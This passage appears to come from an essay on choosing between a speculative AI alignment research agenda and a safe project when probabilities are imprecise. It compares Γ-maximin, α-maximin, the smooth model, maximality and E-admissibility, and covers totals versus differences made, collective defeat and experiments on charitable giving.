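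α describes an attitude, so evidence can't settle its value. Two funders who agree about everything in the proposal may still disagree about the grant because one has an α of 0.15 and the other has an α of 0.25, and they would find it hard to identify what they disagree about.

### The smooth model

The economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule that uses the whole set and not only its ends. Their smooth model needs a weight $\mu(p)$ for each function in the set, and a function $\phi$ whose curvature expresses the funder's attitude to ambiguity. The value of an option is

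$$\phi^{-1}\!\left(\sum_{p} \mu(p)\, \phi\big(E_p(f)\big)\right).$$

The funder converts each expected value into a score with $\phi$, averages the scores, and converts the average back into units of value. If $\phi$ is a straight line, the result is the ordinary average of the expected values. If $\phi$ flattens as expected values rise, low values lower the result more than high values raise it.

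Suppose the funder puts equal weight on the two ends of the range, where S is worth 0.1 and 10. The plain average is 5.05. With a square-root attitude, the scores are 0.316 and 3.162. Squaring their average, 1.739, gives a value of about 3.0, so the funder backs S. A logarithmic attitude gives the geometric mean of 0.1 and 10, which is 1.0, so the funder chooses R. Of the attitudes between these two, a cube root gives 2.2 and a fourth root gives 1.9. The funder's choice switches from S to R somewhere between the cube root and the fourth root, which few people could tell apart by introspection.

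The choice of weights matters at least as much as the curve. The table applies both attitudes to three weightings of the same range.

| Weights on the set | Plain average | Square-root attitude | Logarithmic attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on each end | 5.05 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Equal weight to each value of $p$ | 5.05 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Equal weight to each order of magnitude | 2.15 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The logarithmic and square-root funders both back S if every value of $p$ gets equal weight, and both turn it down if every order of magnitude does. They choose differently only in the top row, where just the lowest and highest values of $p$ count.

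The smooth model requires weights, so it is of limited use to a funder who adopted a set because no weighting seemed justified. It suits a funder who has weights but doesn't fully trust them, and lets them hold back in proportion to their distrust. A funder who fully trusted the weights would have odds of 5.05 percent in the first two rows, and would need some other reason to value S at less than 5.05.

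### Which kind of caution favours the safe project

Choosing R over S takes a particular kind of prudence, as the philosopher Lara Buchak has shown. Buchak imagines a world that may turn out terribly (a value of −100), wonderfully (100) or neither (0). A donor can support one of three programmes. A steady programme adds slightly more than 1 unit if neither extreme happens. Existential insurance, such as a campaign against nuclear weapons, lowers the probability of the terrible event by 0.01. An existential lottery ticket, such as a plan to settle Mars, raises the probability of the wonderful event by 0.01. Each adds exactly 1 unit in expectation, so a donor who maximises expected value is indifferent between them.

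A risk-avoidant donor, in Buchak's sense, knows the odds but gives more weight to worse outcomes. They start from the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by less than the probability of getting it. Suppose that each extreme event has a probability of 10 percent and that the donor squares the probabilities of improvement. The status quo is then worth $-100 + 0.9^2 \times 100 + 0.1^2 \times 100 = -18$. Insurance raises this by 1.81, the steady programme by 1.00 and the lottery ticket by 0.21. The risk-avoidant donor therefore buys insurance, which adds value where things are worst.

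Ambiguity changes the order. Buchak next supposes that nobody knows exactly how far the insurance or the lottery ticket shifts the odds. The shift lies somewhere between $0.01 - s$ and $0.01 + s$, where $s$ is at most 0.01. Under α-maximin each of these programmes is worth

$$100\big[\alpha(0.01+s) + (1-\alpha)(0.01-s)\big] = 1 + 100s(2\alpha - 1).$$

For any α below one half, this value is less than 1. When $s$ is 0.005 and α is 0.25, it is 0.75, while the steady programme is still worth 1. The insurance and the lottery ticket have equal value because expected value doesn't depend on whether the extra units arrive in good states or bad ones.

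When the three programmes are equally good on average, only ambiguity aversion can put the steady one first. Risk aversion favours the insurance, while risk seeking favours the lottery ticket. Much alignment research resembles insurance because it aims to avert a disaster. A funder who wants to reject such an agenda out of caution therefore has to appeal to its unclear odds, and for a funder averse to both risk and ambiguity, the first aversion supports the agenda while the second counts against it. S has an advantage that Buchak's programmes lack, because the midpoint of its range is two and a half times the value of R.

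Laura Duffy applied similar ideas to real causes in *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a 2023 report from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that compares ways of doing good. The report covers two kinds of project to reduce the risk of catastrophes that could end or cripple civilisation. "Risky" projects have a larger expected effect than "conservative" ones, but are less likely to have any effect and more likely to do harm. Duffy generated many estimates of each project's expected effect, then combined them, giving extra weight to the worst ones.

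Each score in the table is roughly the number of zeros in the benefit per $1,000, so 3 means at least a thousand units and −3 means a loss of more than a thousand. The "long-term" projects are credited with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years, and the "near-term" ones with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years.

| Project | Expected value | Lower ambiguity aversion | Higher ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
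| Risky, long-term | 5 | 3 | −5 |
| Conservative, long-term | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Risky, near-term | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Conservative, near-term | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mild ambiguity aversion lowers the risky long-term project's score by about two orders of magnitude and puts it behind its conservative counterpart. Stronger aversion makes it worse than doing nothing. The conservative projects keep their scores throughout, so ambiguity aversion here counts against the work on catastrophic risk with the least certain effects, rather than against all such work.

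The negative scores depend on the possibility of harm. S can fail but can't backfire, so no amount of ambiguity aversion could bring its value below 0.1. A speculative agenda that might speed up dangerous AI development would be closer to the risky projects in the table. Duffy also warns that the results depend on the inputs, many of which are guesses. Rethink Priorities has since planned to keep calculating expected values while also applying risk-averse theories, to find projects that do well under several theories.

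### How pessimistic the rule is

Γ-maximin can forgo a large possible gain to avoid a tiny possible loss. Suppose the alternative to S were worth 0.11 instead of 2. The alternative would then be better only if the chance of success were below 0.11 percent, which is about the lowest thousandth of the range. A funder following Γ-maximin would still choose it, gaining at most 0.01 and forgoing up to 9.89.

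A defender can fairly reply that the width of an interval does not measure its plausibility, so without weights on the set there is no basis for calling the bottom thousandth of the range unlikely. But the defender must then hold that the funder has no idea how plausible the bottom of the range is compared with the rest. Few people who have read a research proposal know that little. They may be unable to choose between several weightings and still be sure that nearly all the weight belongs above 0.11 percent.

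Troffaes points out that Γ-maximin would be the best you could do if an opponent could choose the probabilities to minimise your expected gain. Some of a funder's problems involve opponents, such as defending a computer system against attackers who study the defence. But nobody responds to a grant by changing the chance that a theory of agency will work.

The rule can select an option that isn't best under any probability function in the set. Troffaes's coin example also includes an option that pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Γ-maximin selects it, since no other bet on the coin has a lowest expected value above 2.28. Yet for every permitted chance of heads, some other bet has an expected value of at least 2.4. This can't happen when S and R are the only options, because R is best whenever $p$ is below 2 percent, but it could happen to a funder with more applicants to choose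 from.

Another weakness is that one extreme opinion can decide the result. Suppose S paid 3,000, so that its lowest expected value was 3 and the funder chose it. If one more adviser then gave S a 0.05 percent chance of success, that value would fall to 1.5 and the funder would choose R instead, even if fifty other advisers had said 10 percent. With a payoff of 100, small changes of this kind would not alter the choice of R, because the low end would have to rise to 2 percent to overturn it.

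It is more vulnerable to doubts about R, whose value is certain only because we stipulated it. If R's value ranged from 0.05 to 4, Γ-maximin would favour S, because S's worst case is 0.1 and R's is 0.05. Yet both values are close to zero, and the comparison depends on two extreme guesses. A contributor to the online discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* complains more broadly that once the set of probabilities is wide enough to reflect deep uncertainty, every option looks catastrophic at its worst, and the rule amounts to picking the least catastrophic one.

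Softer rules reduce these problems but don't remove them. Mogensen, like the philosophers Richard Bradley and Katie Steele, argues more generally that a funder whose evidence leaves S and R unranked has no preference between them, so a rule that requires a preference imposes one that the evidence doesn't support. This objection applies to α-maximin at nearly every value of α as much as to Γ-maximin.

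### Applying the rule to the choice of a rule

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, tests decision rules by applying them to themselves. Suppose you don't know which decisions you will face, and you use a rule to choose how to make them. If the rule then forbids you to follow it, Pettigrew calls it self-undermining and argues that it can't be the correct account of rational choice. If it were, following it would be irrational, but it can't be irrational to follow the correct account.

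He thinks this is a better test than the familiar examples in which someone loses money over a series of bets. A rule that does badly in one series might make up for it elsewhere, and judging whether it does requires a decision rule. Using the rule being tested to make that judgment avoids begging the question against it.

*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) gives a simple case in which Γ-maximin fails. It takes Ellsberg's four bets, with prizes of £10, and adds a guaranteed £1 to each of the ambiguous ones, II and III. Γ-maximin still selects bet I over II, because their lowest expected values are £3.33 and £1, and bet IV over III, where they are £6.67 and £4.33.

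Now suppose you must make a plan before you learn which pair of bets you will get, and each pair is equally likely. If you plan to take I and IV, you can expect £5 whatever the colour of the ball. On red, for instance, bet I would pay £10 and bet IV nothing. If you plan to take II and III, you can expect £6 whatever the colour. The second plan is better by £1 on every probability function, so Γ-maximin selects it, even though Γ-maximin rejects both of its bets when they are actually on offer.

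A foundation could find itself in the same position. Suppose a second speculative agenda pays 100 in exactly the cases where S would fail, so its expected value runs from 90 to 99.9. There is an even chance that the foundation will have to choose between S and R, and an even chance that it will have to choose between the second agenda and a safe project worth 91. Γ-maximin favours the safe project in either choice, which gives an average of $(2+91)/2 = 46.5$. Backing the speculative agenda in either choice gives an average of 50, whether or not S would succeed. If the trustees used Γ-maximin to write instructions for their staff in advance, they would tell them to fund S over R.

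Pettigrew's (2025) lecture handout, *Choosing from a point of view*, puts the problem in terms of delegation. A person who uses a strongly self-undermining rule would not be happy for anyone else who uses it to choose on their behalf. The handout lists Γ-maximin under a milder heading, for rules whose users would object to some fellow users choosing for them. But the stronger description applies in the modified Ellsberg case, because Γ-maximin forbids the only plan that follows Γ-maximin.

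The result also appears outside contrived pairs of decisions. In the 2023 paper, Pettigrew considers someone who will choose between two options whose payoffs are equally likely to take any value between fixed limits. For every range of probabilities he tried that started at 0, Γ-maximin favoured adopting a different rule, which uses the midpoint of the range. The funder's range is close to one of these, and under the midpoint rule, the funder funds S.

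Pettigrew and colleagues consider several responses to this problem. One could apply Γ-maximin only to first-order choices, not to plans. But its supporters offer it as a rule for any decision with suitable probabilities and payoffs, and plans have both. One could also change how people revise their probabilities when they learn which decision they face, which the three philosophers see as a serious drawback. Or one could adopt the better plan and stick to it. A funder who does that still uses Γ-maximin, but only once, to choose a policy, and no longer has a simple argument from Γ-maximin against S.

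The objection has little force for a single grant. If the funder knows that the choice will be between S and R, the only plans are to pick S and to pick R, and Γ-maximin favours R both as a plan and as a grant. The conflict arises when the funder expects different decisions whose uncertainties offset one another. Foundations that make many grants often expect this, and Buchak notes that ambiguity aversion can then favour splitting the money between projects. Γ-maximin can also lead a funder to refuse free information, which is awkward when considering a pilot study.

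### Spending other people's money

The best case for a cautious rule may come from the funder's position rather than the theory of rational choice. People who run foundations or government programmes usually spend other people's money. If they fund S and it fails, they will have to explain why they acted on an estimate of 5 percent when a respected adviser had said 0.1 percent. If they fund R, they can say that the grant had an expected value of 2 on every estimate they took seriously. They might owe that assurance to the people whose money they spend, though they would not if the money were their own.

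This defence also explains why a sensible person could use Γ-maximin at work and ordinary expected value at home. A trustee has no authority to favour one informed estimate over another with somebody else's money. The defence doesn't assume that pessimism is more rational than optimism.

This argument is weaker than it looks, though, because the assurance is one-sided. A trustee who funds R would have just as much trouble explaining to an optimistic donor why the foundation passed over S, which could be worth 10. If the donors gave their money for long shots, turning S down could itself be a breach of trust. A duty of care also doesn't obviously require an α of 0. A trustee who gives the best case a quarter of the weight would fund S and still be cautious by any ordinary standard.

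A trustee also has to decide whose attitude to ambiguity should count. Buchak lists the giver's attitude, the recipients' attitude and some objective standard, and suggests that many ways of deciding will lead to aversion to risk, ambiguity or both, since many people are averse to them. But ambiguity aversion mostly disappeared for unlikely gains in experiments by Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, so a trustee who defers to ordinary people's attitudes can't assume that they would object to the unclear odds of S.

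If alignment research is for everyone a dangerous AI system might harm, the trustee's duty may be owed to them rather than to the donors. A trustee acting for them should worry about how badly things could go for them, of which a wasted grant is only a small part.

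## The worst case of the world or the worst case of the grant

A funder who wants to be cautious on behalf of the people a dangerous AI system might harm has to choose between two worst cases. The first is the worst case for the total outcome, which includes every harm and benefit, whoever causes it. The second is the worst case for the difference made, which is how much better the outcome is than if the funder had done nothing. How badly things could go for those people depends mostly on the danger, and one grant changes that very little.

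With a single probability function, expected totals and expected differences always rank grants in the same order, because the expected difference is the expected total minus the expected value of the world without the grant, and that baseline is the same for every option. With a set of functions, the baseline varies from one function to the next, so a grant may have its lowest expected total on one function and its smallest expected difference on another. Γ-maximin ranks grants only by their lowest expected values, so its ranking can depend on whether the funder applies it to totals or to differences.

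This problem doesn't show up in the running example, because S is worth 100 if it succeeds, whatever else happens in the world. But research to prevent a catastrophe has value only if the catastrophe would otherwise have happened.

### One grant, two verdicts

Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units of value, and the funder's evidence is consistent with any probability $q$ of it happening from 5 to 50 percent. Real estimates are at least this far apart. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, cite a literature review and a conference survey in which estimates of extinction risk run from around 1 to 50 percent. The speculative agenda would prevent the catastrophe if it succeeded, and its chance of success, $p$, is again between 0.1 and 10 percent, independent of $q$. The reliable project is much smaller than R and adds 0.02 units for certain.

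Funding the agenda gives an expected total of $-100q(1-p)$ and makes a difference of $100qp$. Funding the reliable project gives an expected total of $-100q + 0.02$ and makes a difference of 0.02. The highest and lowest values occur at the ends of the ranges for $p$ and $q$, so it is enough to check the four combinations of endpoints.

| Danger $q$ | Chance of success $p$ | Total with agenda | Total with reliable project | Difference agenda makes | Difference reliable project makes |
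|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | −4.995 | −4.98 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 10% | −4.5 | −4.98 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.1% | −49.95 | −49.98 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 10% | −45 | −49.98 | 5 | 0.02 |

Two funders with the same evidence and values can both use Γ-maximin and reach opposite decisions. The one who applies it to totals compares −49.95 with −49.98 and funds the agenda, while the one who applies it to differences compares 0.005 with 0.02 and rejects it.

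The total is worst when the danger is high, which is also when the research matters most. The agenda then adds 0.05 even at its lowest chance of success. The difference is smallest when the danger is low, because preventing something unlikely achieves little. Both funders take their $p$ from the adviser most pessimistic about the research, but the one who looks at totals takes $q$ from the most alarmed adviser, and the one who looks at differences takes it from the least alarmed. At a 0.1 percent chance of success, the agenda beats the reliable project if $q$ is above 20 percent, so the funder who looks at totals prefers the agenda if even one credible adviser puts the danger that high, while the one who looks at differences prefers it only if all of them do.

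The agenda does better on totals because both ends of its range are higher. The expected total ranges from −49.95 to −4.5 with the agenda and from −49.98 to −4.98 with the reliable project. The agenda's range is about 1 percent wider, so its advantage doesn't come from making the future less ambiguous.

The conflict is also limited to cases where the reliable project is worth between 0.005 and 0.05. If the project were worth 2, like R, the worst total with it would be −48, and Γ-maximin would reject the agenda on either reading. The conflict also doesn't arise for research that pays off only if the world avoids catastrophe, for instance by making a safe future richer. Such research makes the least difference when the danger is high, which is also when the total is lowest, so both readings use the same function.

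### What happens when the best case counts too

Under α-maximin, which reading favours the agenda more depends on α. Compared with doing nothing, the agenda raises the score for the total by $0.05 + 0.45\alpha$, while its score for the difference made is $0.005 + 4.995\alpha$. The first is larger when α is 0, and the second is larger once α is above about 0.01.

With α at 0.25, the agenda is worth 0.16 on totals and 1.25 on differences. If the reliable project were worth 1, a funder looking at totals would now reject the agenda, while one looking at differences would fund it. The total is highest when the danger is low, and there even a 10 percent chance of success adds only 0.5. The difference is largest, at 5, when the danger is high. So looking at totals helps research against catastrophe only if the funder gives the best case almost no weight.

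The same calculation has an uncomfortable implication for a funder who looks at the difference a grant makes. The best case is a world in great danger, because the grant can do the most there.

### Ambiguity aversion and benevolence

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) discusses a man called Jon who has a preference of this kind. Jon hears of a landslide and can join the rescue. If the landslide is severe, his help saves six more people and fourteen still die. If it is mild, his help saves two and one still dies. Jon hopes that it is severe. His hope is not benevolent by the paper's definition, which is to prefer one thing to another exactly when it is better. The paper allows that the hope may be harmless, since Jon has no control over the landslide and should help either way.

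They mainly argue that people choose badly when they are averse to risk or ambiguity in the difference they themselves make. To show this for ambiguity, they imagine two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Someone will draw one ball from each. Two donors, Bussaba and Rochana, each choose an urn to bet on. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A winning bet saves 10 lives on the known urn and, say, 10.5 on the unknown one.

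Suppose both donors think the chance of black in the unknown urn is somewhere between 40 and 60 percent.

1. A bet on the known urn saves 5 lives in expectation. A bet on the unknown urn saves between 4.2 and 6.3.
2. Γ-maximin, applied to the lives that each donor saves, favours the known urn, because 5 is more than 4.2. So does α-maximin with any α below about 0.38. Each donor's calculation is the same whatever the other does, so both choose the known urn.
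3. The ball from that urn is either black or red, so exactly one of them wins, and together they save 10 lives.
4. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one of them would again have won, and they would have saved 10.5 lives.

The donors bring about an outcome that both can see in advance is certain to be worse than another they could have had. Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat. They argue that it differs from ordinary coordination failures, such as when two friends who want to have lunch together miss each other because they guess wrongly where the other will go. The friends fail because of a false belief, but Bussaba and Rochana agree about the odds, each know what the other will do, and want the same lives saved, so only their preferences can be at fault.

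Donors who dislike ambiguity in the total number of lives saved might also both choose the known urn, if each expected the other to. But they could avoid this by agreeing on a plan. Once Rochana has agreed to bet on the unknown urn, Bussaba can make the total certain by doing the same, and neither has a reason to back out. Donors who care about the difference they each make would both have a reason to break the agreement.

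Foundations could make the same mistake. If two agendas rest on opposite assumptions about how future AI systems will work, one may succeed in exactly the cases where the other fails. Two foundations, each considering one of the agendas, might both choose a safer and smaller project when they could have been sure of one success by funding both agendas.

How much this counts against the difference-maker is open to dispute. Greaves and colleagues admit that someone could deny any tension between benevolence and collective defeat, though they find that position unattractive. Their further argument against risk aversion doesn't carry over to ambiguity aversion. Suppose that if you do nothing, the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A makes it worth 20 or 10, and option B makes it worth 10 or 22. B is better for the world, since it offers even chances of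 10 and 22 rather than 10 and 20. But A adds 10 for certain, while B adds either nothing or 22, so someone averse enough to risk in their own difference picks A. Ambiguity aversion doesn't lead a funder acting alone into this mistake, because if one option unanimously dominates the other, α-maximin selects it on either reading. The case against ambiguity aversion about differences therefore depends on there being other funders.

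Donors can avoid the defeat if they care about the difference they make together. But it is hard to say why the group should include only Bussaba and Rochana, and Greaves and colleagues suspect that extending the group will lead back to caring about the total.

### What counts as doing nothing

The difference an option makes also depends on a baseline, which Greaves and colleagues accept for the sake of argument. For a foundation, the baseline may be unclear. Suppose it already supports the agenda, and the grant renews each year unless the staff step in. Doing nothing then means funding the agenda, so continuing to fund it makes a difference of 0. Switching to the reliable project makes a difference of between −4.98 and 0.015, so under Γ-maximin the foundation keeps funding the agenda.

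The same foundation would turn down the same agenda from a new applicant. It is hard to see why the wording of a renewal clause should matter so much, and it wouldn't matter at all if the foundation compared totals.

### The appeal to a meaningful life

Many people still prefer the safer charity after hearing all this. Greaves and colleagues suggest that these people want their own lives to be meaningful. Someone whose donations save hundreds of children from malaria has done something significant. Someone who gives the same money to prevent an extinction that was never going to happen may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues don't call the preference wrong, because they don't assume that benevolence is the only thing that matters morally.

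They limit this concession. Many donors hope to find meaning by being benevolent. Once these donors accept that their preference works against benevolence, they can't coherently claim that acting on it gives their lives more of the meaning they wanted.

A defender might answer that vanity can't be the whole explanation, because we also object when other people waste money. If a rich stranger gave millions to a project with a 99 percent chance of achieving nothing, we might protest without caring about the meaning of the stranger's life. That seems right, but we could be protesting because of the children the money might have helped, and concern for them is concern for the total.

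### Background facts

Comparing totals also has a drawback, because facts that no grant can change may reverse the ranking. Suppose the advisers who fear catastrophe most also expect the fastest progress in AI, and fast progress would bring other benefits, such as cheaper medicine, that neither grant affects. Let the expected value of these benefits rise steadily from 0 when $q$ is 5 percent to 60 when $q$ is 50 percent.

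Without a grant, the world is now worth −5 at the low end of the danger and 10 at the high end. The worst case has moved to the low end, where the total is −4.995 with the agenda and −4.98 with the reliable project. A funder applying Γ-maximin to totals therefore now rejects the agenda, although the research would prevent as much harm as before at every combination of $p$ and $q$. If the funder instead applies the rule to the difference each grant makes, the medicine has no effect, because it is there with or without the grant.

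The usual independence axiom rules out this kind of reversal, but Gilboa and Schmeidler's weaker axiom allows it because the value of the medicine varies from state to state. But if opinions about medicine had nothing to do with opinions about the danger, the benefits would shift both worst cases by the same amount and the agenda would stay ahead. The problem comes from facts whose odds rise or fall with $q$. There may be many, and the funder would need a view on all of them.

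Background facts sometimes ought to matter. Greaves and MacAskill describe a person who will already receive $100 if a ball drawn from an unknown urn is red. The person can add a bet on black, either from the same urn or from one known to be half red and half black. The bet on the unknown urn is more ambiguous on its own, but combined with the existing bet it guarantees $100, so someone who dislikes ambiguity in what they end up with should take it. An ambiguity-averse person who considered only the difference the new bet makes would choose the known urn and give up that guarantee.

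Economists have argued about similar cases. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, object that if choices like Ellsberg's are rational, then so is letting irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision, which most economists would consider absurd. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the implications they find unreasonable come from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. The urn example supports Siniscalchi because the existing bet depends on the same ball and is therefore relevant. The medicine example is harder to defend because the medicine doesn't make the research a better or worse hedge against catastrophe. The ranking changes only because Γ-maximin uses a different adviser's odds.

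### What donors do

Greaves and colleagues also guess that something like a wish for meaning, together with aversion to risk or ambiguity, draws many philanthropists to safer causes. In *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022) report an experiment relevant to part of this guess. They recruited 1,506 people through an online panel representative of the UK and analysed the answers of the 1,245 who passed enough checks of attention and understanding.

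The experiment used six real charities. Three were "sure-thing" charities, which hand out deworming drugs, cash and bed nets. The other three were "probabilistic" charities, which work on epidemics, nuclear war and risks from AI. The AI charity was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long pursued mathematical alignment research. Participants first earned 75 pence, were shown one charity of each kind, and could give some of the money to one of the two. They then did two tasks that measured their attitudes. In one, they chose how many of 25 boxes to open, earning 2 pence for each, knowing that a bomb in one box would wipe out their winnings. In the other, they put prices on bets on an urn whose contents they knew and an urn whose contents they didn't. Finally, they could give some of these new winnings to one charity, which the experimenters picked at random.

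Most donors preferred sure-thing charities. In the first choice, 36 percent of participants gave something, and 85 percent of those donors picked a sure-thing charity. In the last choice, 36 percent gave when shown a sure-thing charity, compared with 23 percent when shown a probabilistic one. About a third of participants were averse to ambiguity in the urn task, and 84 percent were averse to risk in the box task. But neither attitude predicted which kind of charity people chose, and further tests suggested the effect was close to zero.

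The main analysis of the first choice covered only 307 donors, so it can't exclude a modest effect. The chance of choosing a probabilistic charity changed by an estimated 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5, for each penny of difference between a person's prices for the two urns. That chance could still differ by about 6 points between someone who priced the urns 5 pence apart and someone who priced them equally.

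People who gave to a probabilistic charity tended to rate it as more effective, so many donors may prefer charities with certain results because they think those charities do more good. Risk may also give people an excuse to keep their money, as Christine Exley found in an experiment that *I Choose For You* (2026) summarises. That could explain why fewer people gave to probabilistic charities in the last choice, but not why those who gave in the first choice preferred charities with certain results.

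One result fits the idea that benevolent people worry less about whether they themselves make a difference. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes classed 12 percent of participants as pure altruists, based on how they described their past giving. In the last choice, the gap between the two kinds of charity was about 18 percentage points more favourable to the probabilistic ones among pure altruists than among other participants. This is weak evidence, because the first choice showed no such pattern.

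The experiment differs in several ways from funding a speculative agenda. The sums were under a pound, and the urn task measured participants' attitudes to their own money. A separate group rated the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's likelihood of success at about 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, so participants probably didn't think its chance was only a few percent. Still, a foundation that rejects S because its donors dislike ambiguity would need better evidence that they dislike it when they give.

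### Foundations, governments and private donors

A government has the best reason to look at totals. Its citizens face the danger whether or not it funds any research, and it answers to them for what happens. The philosopher Thomas Nagel observed that public morality tends to be more consequentialist than private morality, and Greaves and MacAskill suggest this is partly because more is at stake. A government also has many agencies making separate grants. If each agency looked at the worst case of its own grants, they could end up like Bussaba and Rochana.

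Caution about totals can conflict with other things governments care about, such as fairness. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, prove that in a classic model of public risk, spreading risks more equally makes the total more ambiguous. For a simple illustration with known odds, suppose one person is certain to die and another is safe, so the number of deaths is exactly one. If each instead has an independent 50 percent chance of dying, which seems fairer, the number could be zero, one or two. A planner who wants certainty about the total would have to prefer the arrangement that seems less fair. Aversion to ambiguity in the total should therefore not be a government's only principle.

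A foundation can't appeal to the meaning of its life. Its trustees may wish to say that every grant achieved something, which is a wish about the difference the foundation makes and has all the problems of baselines and collective defeat. A foundation whose purpose is to prevent AI catastrophes does better to consider the total harm from such catastrophes and leave out cheaper medicine. This is a compromise, since a purely benevolent funder would count the medicine too. But a charter can limit what a foundation is responsible for, and that limit excludes most of the background facts that could reverse its choices. In this section's example, a foundation applying Γ-maximin in this way would fund the agenda.

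Private donors have more freedom. If they want to know that their own money helped someone, they may look at the difference it makes, and they don't have to justify turning down a speculative agenda. Donors who say they only want the world to go better can't use this defence, but they can coordinate with other donors by giving through a shared fund whose managers look at totals.

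## Rules that permit both: maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance

Γ-maximin and α-maximin select a grant even when the evidence leaves S and R unranked. Some decision theorists think a rule should only exclude the options that the evidence counts against and leave the funder to choose among the rest. Maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance all work this way, and all three permit either S or R. They give different answers once a third project is added.

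### Three ways to exclude an option

Write $A$ for the menu of available options and $\mathcal{P}$, as before, for the set of probabilities.

- Interval dominance excludes an option if some other option's lowest expected value is above its highest. An option $f$ survives if, for every $g$ in $A$, $\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} E_p(f) \ge \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} E_p(g)$.
- Maximality excludes an option if a single alternative unanimously dominates it. An option $f$ survives if, for every $g$ in $A$, there is a $p$ in $\mathcal{P}$ with $E_p(f) \ge E_p(g)$.
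- E-admissibility excludes an option unless it is best, or ties for best, on at least one probability function. An option $f$ survives if there is a $p$ in $\mathcal{P}$ such that, for every $g$ in $A$, $E_p(f) \ge E_p(g)$.

*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives definitions of maximality and E-admissibility that differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". Maximality permits an option if, for every rival, there is a probability function that ranks the option at least as high as that rival. The function can differ from rival to rival. E-admissibility requires a single function that ranks the option at least as high as all its rivals. Maximality therefore permits every E-admissible option, and interval dominance permits every option that maximality does.

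S and R are each best under some probability function, so all three rules permit both. The same is true for any payoff of S between 20 and 2,000. In all these cases, the funder may fund the speculative agenda but is not required to.

Interval dominance is the easiest rule to apply, because it needs only the two ends of each option's expected-value range, but it permits choices that nobody should make. The two versions of an agenda described earlier succeed in the same circumstances, and one is worth 100 if it succeeds and the other 110. The second is better whatever $p$ is, but interval dominance permits the first because their ranges overlap. The rule in effect compares the first version at a 10 percent chance of success with the second at 0.1 percent, even though both versions have the same chance of success.

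Troffaes gives a similar example in which a coin's chance of heads lies between 28 and 70 percent. One bet pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. Another pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. The second has a higher expected value for every chance of heads in that range, but interval dominance still permits the first. Of the six bets Troffaes considers, interval dominance permits five, maximality four and E-admissibility three. He calls the set that interval dominance leaves "arguably too large", and a funder who can calculate expected values under each probability function has no reason to use it.

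### A compromise project

Suppose a third group applies with a project, M, that needs the whole grant. M would build a safety test worth 1 for certain and develop a small part of the theory behind S, which would add 40 if the agenda succeeds. M is therefore worth $1 + 40p$.

| Chance of success | S | R | M | 40% to S, 60% to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 2 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 1% | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
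| 2% | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 3% | 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 5 | 5.2 |

M is better than S if $p$ is below about 1.7 percent, and better than R if $p$ is above 2.5 percent. Neither S nor R beats M on every probability function, so maximality permits M. But for every value of $p$, at least one of them beats M by 0.2 or more, so M is never best and E-admissibility forbids it.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the funder divides the money. Returns are linear, so giving 40 percent to S and 60 percent to R yields

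$$0.4 \times 100p + 0.6 \times 2 = 1.2 + 40p,$$

which is 0.2 more than M on every function. The division depends on $p$ exactly as much as M does, so the funder can compare the two without knowing $p$. The proportions don't have to be exact either. Any division that gives S between 38 and 50 percent of the money beats M throughout the range.

If the funder can also choose this division, maximality forbids M too. Interval dominance still permits M, because the division's range of 1.24 to 5.2 overlaps M's range of 1.04 to 5. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore disagree about M only when the funder can't divide the grant, perhaps because S requires a full-time team that costs the whole grant.

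### What comparing two projects at a time misses

*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) gives a simpler example of the same kind. One bet pays 1 if an event happens, a second pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third option pays 0.4 either way. The event's probability is between 0.25 and 0.75, so each bet's expected value is also in that range. Γ-maximin requires the sure 0.4 because either bet could be worth as little as 0.25. Maximality permits it because neither bet is worth more than 0.4 at every probability in the range. E-admissibility forbids it because at every probability at least one of the bets is worth 0.5 or more.

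Under maximality, the funder compares options two at a time. M survives the comparison with S because $p$ may be low, and the comparison with R because $p$ may be high, even though $p$ can't be both at once.

Schervish and colleagues prove that if an option is best on no function in the set, some mixture of the options that are best on at least one function beats it on every function. A mixture here can be a division of the money or a lottery between the options. The proof covers sets that include their whole boundary, such as the range from 0.1 to 10 percent inclusive. If the menu is finite, it also covers sets that include none of their boundary. In both cases, maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options when every mixture is available. Schervish and colleagues credit the result for the first kind of set to the statistician Peter Walley.

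They also construct a case where the rules disagree even with every mixture available. The set of probability functions includes only part of its boundary, and one function on the edge determines whether an option ever ties for best. Whether the set includes that function changes the verdict of E-admissibility but not that of maximality. This matters to mathematicians who want to know how much a person's choices reveal about their beliefs, but it matters little to a funder, who could never say whether a chance of exactly 0.1 percent belongs in the range.

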